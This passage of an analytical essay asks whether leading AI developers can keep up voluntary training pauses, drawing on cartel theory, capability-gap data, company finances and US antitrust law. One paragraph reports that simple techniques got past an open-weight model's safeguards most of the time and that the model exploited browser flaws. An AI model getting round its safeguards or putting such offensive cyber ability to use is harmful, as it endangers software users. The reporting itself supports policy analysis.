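OpenAI does better on these tests than its critics might have expected. It paused twice when a competitor could have benefited, and there is no sign that it cut either pause short. This disproves the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that no developer will ever stop training its best models unless the law requires it.

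But short pauses are a poor test of patience, because even an impatient company loses little from them. If a company with a yearly discount factor of 0.7 received all its future profits six weeks late, they would be worth 1 − 0.7^(6/52), or about 4 per cent, less today. A much more patient company, with a factor of 0.95, would lose about 0.6 per cent. Either might accept that loss to avoid an embarrassing accident. With a two-year delay, the losses would be 51 per cent and 10 per cent, and only then would it become clear which company was patient. These figures leave out rivals' gains during the pause, which also grow as it gets longer.

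The public record is also biased, because companies announce their restraint but have little reason to announce that they considered stopping and decided against it. Any list of pauses will miss those decisions, just as studies of cartels miss the ones that nobody caught. The embedded evaluators could eventually correct this bias, if the companies let them publish what they find.

Anthropic's delay will be the most informative case, because no accident forced it and the company has given a date. Musk hopes to have a better model than Anthropic's by January or February, and OpenAI and Google will keep working on theirs. If one of these competitors takes a clear lead while Anthropic's security still falls short of its own standard, the company will have to choose between that standard and its competitive position, a choice it has mostly avoided so far.

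## Do AI developers meet the conditions under which restraint has lasted?

Anthropic will have to choose between its security standard and its competitive position only if a rival takes a clear lead, and in late 2026 the leading companies were very close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index that combines many tests. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI estimated that eight points corresponded to about four months of progress. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind, which is also the length of Anthropic's delay.

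The ranking of leading AI models changes often. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A Google model from early September had scored 157. On a different index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Fable 5.2 by 17 November and a newer Google model was third, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

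Three leading firms is a small number by the theory's standards. In the basic pricing model, three firms can hold back together with a discount factor of 0.67, while five need 0.8. But Meta and xAI are also trying to reach the front, and the newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. An agreement would need three to five members, depending on who counts as a rival.

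It is also unclear which company is ahead, because they are good at different things. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model led in mathematics at its release but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite its weak software engineering. A limit on mathematical ability would therefore stop OpenAI first, while a limit on programming would stop Anthropic first. Each company would have a reason to argue for the limit that stops its rival first, and cartels often failed over this kind of bargaining.

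The companies' finances differ even more. Google can pay for AI with its revenue from search advertising, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also launches rockets. Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on AI. A long race would hurt them more than it would hurt Google, so they would have trouble using the threat of one to keep Google restrained.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

Chinese vitamin C producers helped destroy a cartel that had underestimated them. Their closest equivalents in AI are the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

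*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

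Open models lag further in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

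| Ability measured | Measured by | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | About 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 months |

All these figures date closed models from their release, even when they were released only to selected partners. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That could explain why Amodei puts the American lead over China at up to 6 to 12 months. Either way, if the leaders paused for a year and the followers kept their pace, the leaders would probably lose their whole lead.

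Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of what a developer can do with a temporary lead. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar skills. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

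Fasano and colleagues work for one of Zhipu's competitors, but other tests support their findings. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a closed environment. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into all six, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. It couldn't do the same to Chrome.

Restraint at the frontier gave the defenders about five months, which would help much less with a problem that takes five years to solve.

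It is less clear whether the outsiders would keep their pace if the leaders slowed down. Chinese developers would slow down too if they progress mainly by copying American models, but they would take the lead within months if they progress independently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Copying would produce a steady gap, but so would two groups working separately at the same speed.

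Computing power gives the leaders some protection from rivals. Of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022, 72 per cent is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chinese AI developers have fewer chips than the leaders, whereas the Chinese vitamin producers had a cheaper process than the cartel. The developers have enough chips to follow closely, but might not have enough to pull far ahead.

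### What can rivals see?

According to Raschka, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Bogaart and colleagues date the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November. Rivals can therefore check Anthropic's progress every 10 to 12 weeks by buying access on the day of release and testing the model themselves.

If a developer could profit from cheating only by selling a better AI model, detection would be fast enough to sustain restraint. In the basic pricing model, three firms with a yearly discount factor of 0.7 can keep cooperating even if cheating takes almost 14 months to detect. But a developer can also use a new AI model to help build the next one before anyone outside knows that it exists. In the theoretical models of hidden progress, a cheating developer keeps the lead it has built even after its rivals find out.

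Release dates are also too imprecise a measure for enforcing the promises developers made in 2026. A company that secretly started training six weeks before an agreed date could still release its next model on an ordinary schedule.

Vitamin producers solved a similar problem by checking each other's reports against export statistics. Outsiders can now estimate how many AI chips each country imports, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run safety tests, so knowing how many a company has doesn't reveal how it uses them.

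Embedded evaluators could notice a large training run that a company had promised to postpone, since under Amodei's proposal, as ABC News described it, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. But by early December only OpenAI and Anthropic had let them in. The evaluators' task is to examine safety practices, not to tell rivals about a company's training schedule. The company would have to agree to that kind of reporting, and lawyers would worry about it for reasons discussed below.

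The outside auditors due by 31 December will cover more companies, including Google, Meta and xAI's owner, but they will check internal controls rather than how fast the companies develop AI.

### Can they afford to wait?

Cartels tended to break up when a member was short of money. Anthropic isn't short of money, according to the figures it published when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the second quarter brought its first operating profit, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of almost $81 billion for the half-year, mostly from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The recorded value of those notes rose as the company became more valuable.

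Anthropic's future spending is the larger worry. Estimates of what it has committed to pay for computing vary, probably because they include different contracts:

- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.
- Huxiu gives more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion.

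Huxiu's figure comes to $53–66 billion a year if Anthropic spreads the payments evenly. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend most of its revenue on computing it has already committed to buy.

These commitments are somewhat like the debt that weakened restraint in the cartel models, because Anthropic owes the money whether or not it keeps growing. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash, enough for roughly two years of payments at Huxiu's rate even if it earned nothing. During a pause in training, it could also keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers.

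Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months, though a pause of several years might leave it paying for data centres it had expected to need for much better models. OpenAI has published less about its finances, so it is harder to judge how long a pause it could afford.

### Whose patience counts?

Robert Armstrong argued in the Financial Times that investors would push out an executive who was too cautious, but Anthropic's investors would find that very difficult.

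Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Only one is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, will generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

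This structure protects a reckless chief executive just as well as a cautious one. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. He regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic is about as patient as its founders. Public shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and make its shares less attractive as pay.

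Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would take its other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic acted alone in postponing its training run by six weeks. He was too pessimistic about a delay of that length, though he may still be right about longer delays.

OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's filing, that people now expected OpenAI's offering in 2027. While it stays private, OpenAI doesn't have to explain a safety pause to the stock market every quarter. But it still needs money from private investors, so it has to please them. The postponement makes a pause a little easier, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's owners are patient.

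### What would a company gain by breaking ranks?

Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. About 83 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from charging by use, according to Huxiu, so a customer that prefers another model can send its next request there. Some may have left in 2026, when quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', although seasonal effects may have contributed.

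Such large swings make it harder for rivals to tell whether somebody has cheated. Cartels did best in markets that grew moderately, and the AI market is not growing moderately.

A new AI model also loses its advantage quickly. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model only a few weeks before the company released GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Artificial Analysis found that Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

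Suppose a new model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it four months later. If its developer waits six weeks and the rival doesn't, the developer loses $1.5 billion of the $4 billion. If both wait, each still gets its four months, six weeks later. When advantages are short-lived, holding back therefore costs a developer much more if its rivals don't do the same. Short-lived advantages also limit what a developer can gain by going ahead while others wait, because its lead will soon disappear.

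That last point doesn't hold if one company expects to win for good. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy arm, wrote that AI had not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and might level off before it did. But Mowshowitz reads the share filing as basing Anthropic's business plan on "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. According to him, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

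A developer that believes this has a strong reason to defect. In the earlier example of five firms, about a 16 per cent chance of keeping the whole market permanently was enough to justify defecting. With three firms, the figure rises to about 30 per cent because each has more to lose. Having fewer firms therefore favours restraint, but 30 per cent isn't an absurd estimate for someone who thinks the first self-improving AI will decide the contest.

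The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that one developer could win permanently. Different companies have repeatedly taken the lead, and outsiders have caught up with each new model within months. AI that helps to build AI may already be speeding up several companies, which would leave their order unchanged. But what a company does depends on what its leaders believe, and they may still expect a permanent win because it is hard to disprove a prediction about a system nobody has built.

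OpenAI once proposed a way to end such a race, promising in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A rival with that assurance would have less need to hurry. But OpenAI didn't define which projects would qualify, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

### Could they punish or compensate each other?

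If one developer stops holding back, the obvious way for the others to punish it is to race too. But the others then lose whatever they had hoped to gain by going slowly, and if racing is dangerous, it endangers all of them.

Some rivals have another way to put pressure on Anthropic, because they supply it with computing power. According to the investment site inter.capital, SpaceX rents it chips for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Google has an agreement with Anthropic worth about $115 billion, according to Huxiu.

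Neither company seems likely to use this power to enforce restraint. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by ending its contract. As suppliers, both companies also earn more when Anthropic grows and needs more chips. Anthropic also has no comparable power over Google, so it could not make a similar threat in return.

The citric acid producers made any company that sold more than its agreed share buy from the others. AI developers have no equivalent to this gentler remedy because they haven't agreed on shares of anything, so nobody can say who has taken too much or what would make up for it.

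Shared ownership can also give one developer a small stake in another's success. Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, according to the newsletter The State of AI. If $100 of profit moves from Google to Anthropic, Google's shareholders lose $86 instead of $100. That only slightly reduces Google's reason to fear Anthropic's success, and Anthropic gets no share of Google's profit when Google pulls ahead.

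In theory, developers could agree that any developer that exceeded a limit would have to share the resulting research or give the others some of its computing time. They would then have to persuade a court that the agreement wasn't a cartel, since rivals would be limiting their output and compensating each other for exceeding the limit.

### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts won't hear any justification for them. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output.

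Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement between AI developers to delay new models is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to hold back products. If a court saw it as a plain limit on output, the companies would lose the case no matter how dangerous the models were.

The rule of reason might not protect them either, because courts applying it consider only effects on competition. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had based the Sherman Act on the judgment that competition is good, and an industry couldn't exempt itself by claiming to be a special case.

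AI developers might do better in court than the engineers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the sale. They could also point to a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output. The Court did so because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its teams, though the league still lost. Felstead thinks a court might be lenient towards a carefully monitored pause, but that a company's lawyers may not want to take the risk. A company that lost would have to pay three times the damages, and class actions would follow. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government has promised.

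The 1969 lawsuit against American carmakers is a precedent for challenging an agreement to hold back a technology. The alleged agreement in that case hurt the public, but an antitrust official couldn't always tell such an agreement from a sincere one about AI safety, particularly if the AI companies also profited from the delay.

How risky a pause would be depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pauses that follow from safety tests. If a model turns out to have dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The companies could organise this in several ways:

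| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nothing obliges the others to follow |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor can hold each company to its contract |
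| The companies promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se | They can hold each other to the promise |

The features that make a pause work would also help an antitrust prosecutor. A commitment proves that the companies had an agreement, a system for checking compliance reveals its terms, and a penalty for defecting shows that they meant it. Successful cartels needed all three to make their agreements work.

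Antitrust law is most tolerant of restraint when each company watches the others and responds on its own, as in the trigger strategies of economic theory. But AI developers who restrained themselves this way would lack the verification and compensation that helped real cartels last. Even without them, a company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do should expect lawyers to ask whether the rivals' response amounted to accepting the offer.

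### The ways round it

Congress could remove most of the difficulty by ordering developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. It would also replace self-restraint with regulation. The White House accord doesn't have the same effect, because it is voluntary.

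A smaller change would build on laws that already protect some cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests two such laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary limits tied to a demonstrated danger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about computer threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would help developers warn each other about dangerous models, but wouldn't let them agree to stop building such models.

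Officials could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to write new ones. Companies can already request a Business Review, in which the Justice Department gives its opinion of a specific plan. A favourable answer would make a lawsuit by the federal government much less likely, though it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs.

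Common standards are probably the safest way for AI developers to cooperate under antitrust law. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) argues that officials should normally allow companies to develop common safety tests and technical standards for AI. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, reasons that shared tests can help competition by making customers more confident in the products. He would not protect agreements that only set prices or output.

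Under a standard, companies would agree on a safety test, and a developer would delay any model that failed it. Courts have long accepted standards in other industries. But a standard restrains companies only as much as its test does, and rivals who write a test together have a reason to choose one that their next models will pass. If they made the test hard enough to stop everyone for a year, the standard would start to look like a limit on output.

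So the law is most permissive toward audits, shared tests and warnings, and least permissive toward an agreement about speed. If Gan's model is right, an agreement that doesn't cover speed would leave most of the danger in place.

Antitrust law isn't the only obstacle, though. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an exemption before acting on safety, and its pauses show that a company acting alone doesn't need one. A complete exemption would let the leading American companies write a binding agreement, but it wouldn't bring in the Chinese developers or let anyone see what a rival was doing with its chips. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption, because companies could also use it to cover ordinary collusion.

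### The conditions in late 2026

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Present | Three companies lead, though Meta and xAI want to join them |
| Similar firms | Uncertain | Their models are weeks or months apart, but their strengths and finances differ |
| Outsiders can't catch up quickly | Absent | The best open-weight model is about three months behind, although Chinese developers have fewer chips |
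| Rivals can check on each other within months | Uncertain | They can test public models but can't see internal ones, and only two companies have embedded evaluators |
| No firm is desperate for money | Present for now | Anthropic has plenty of cash and Google has other income; OpenAI has published less |
| Owners are willing to wait | Uncertain | Anthropic's founders can resist shareholders, but it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing |
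| Demand is steady or predictable | Absent | Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144 to 45 per cent |
| Breaking ranks gains little | Absent | Customers can switch quickly, and a model released first earns more |
| Nobody expects a final winner | Absent | Some developers think self-improving AI could decide the race |
| Rivals can punish a defector | Uncertain | They can race too, but that also hurts them; SpaceX and Google could cut off some of Anthropic's computing |
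| A defector can compensate the others | Absent | The companies have no agreed limits and no scheme for making up a breach |
| The law allows an agreement | Uncertain | Shared safety tests are fairly safe, but a binding pause might be illegal per se |
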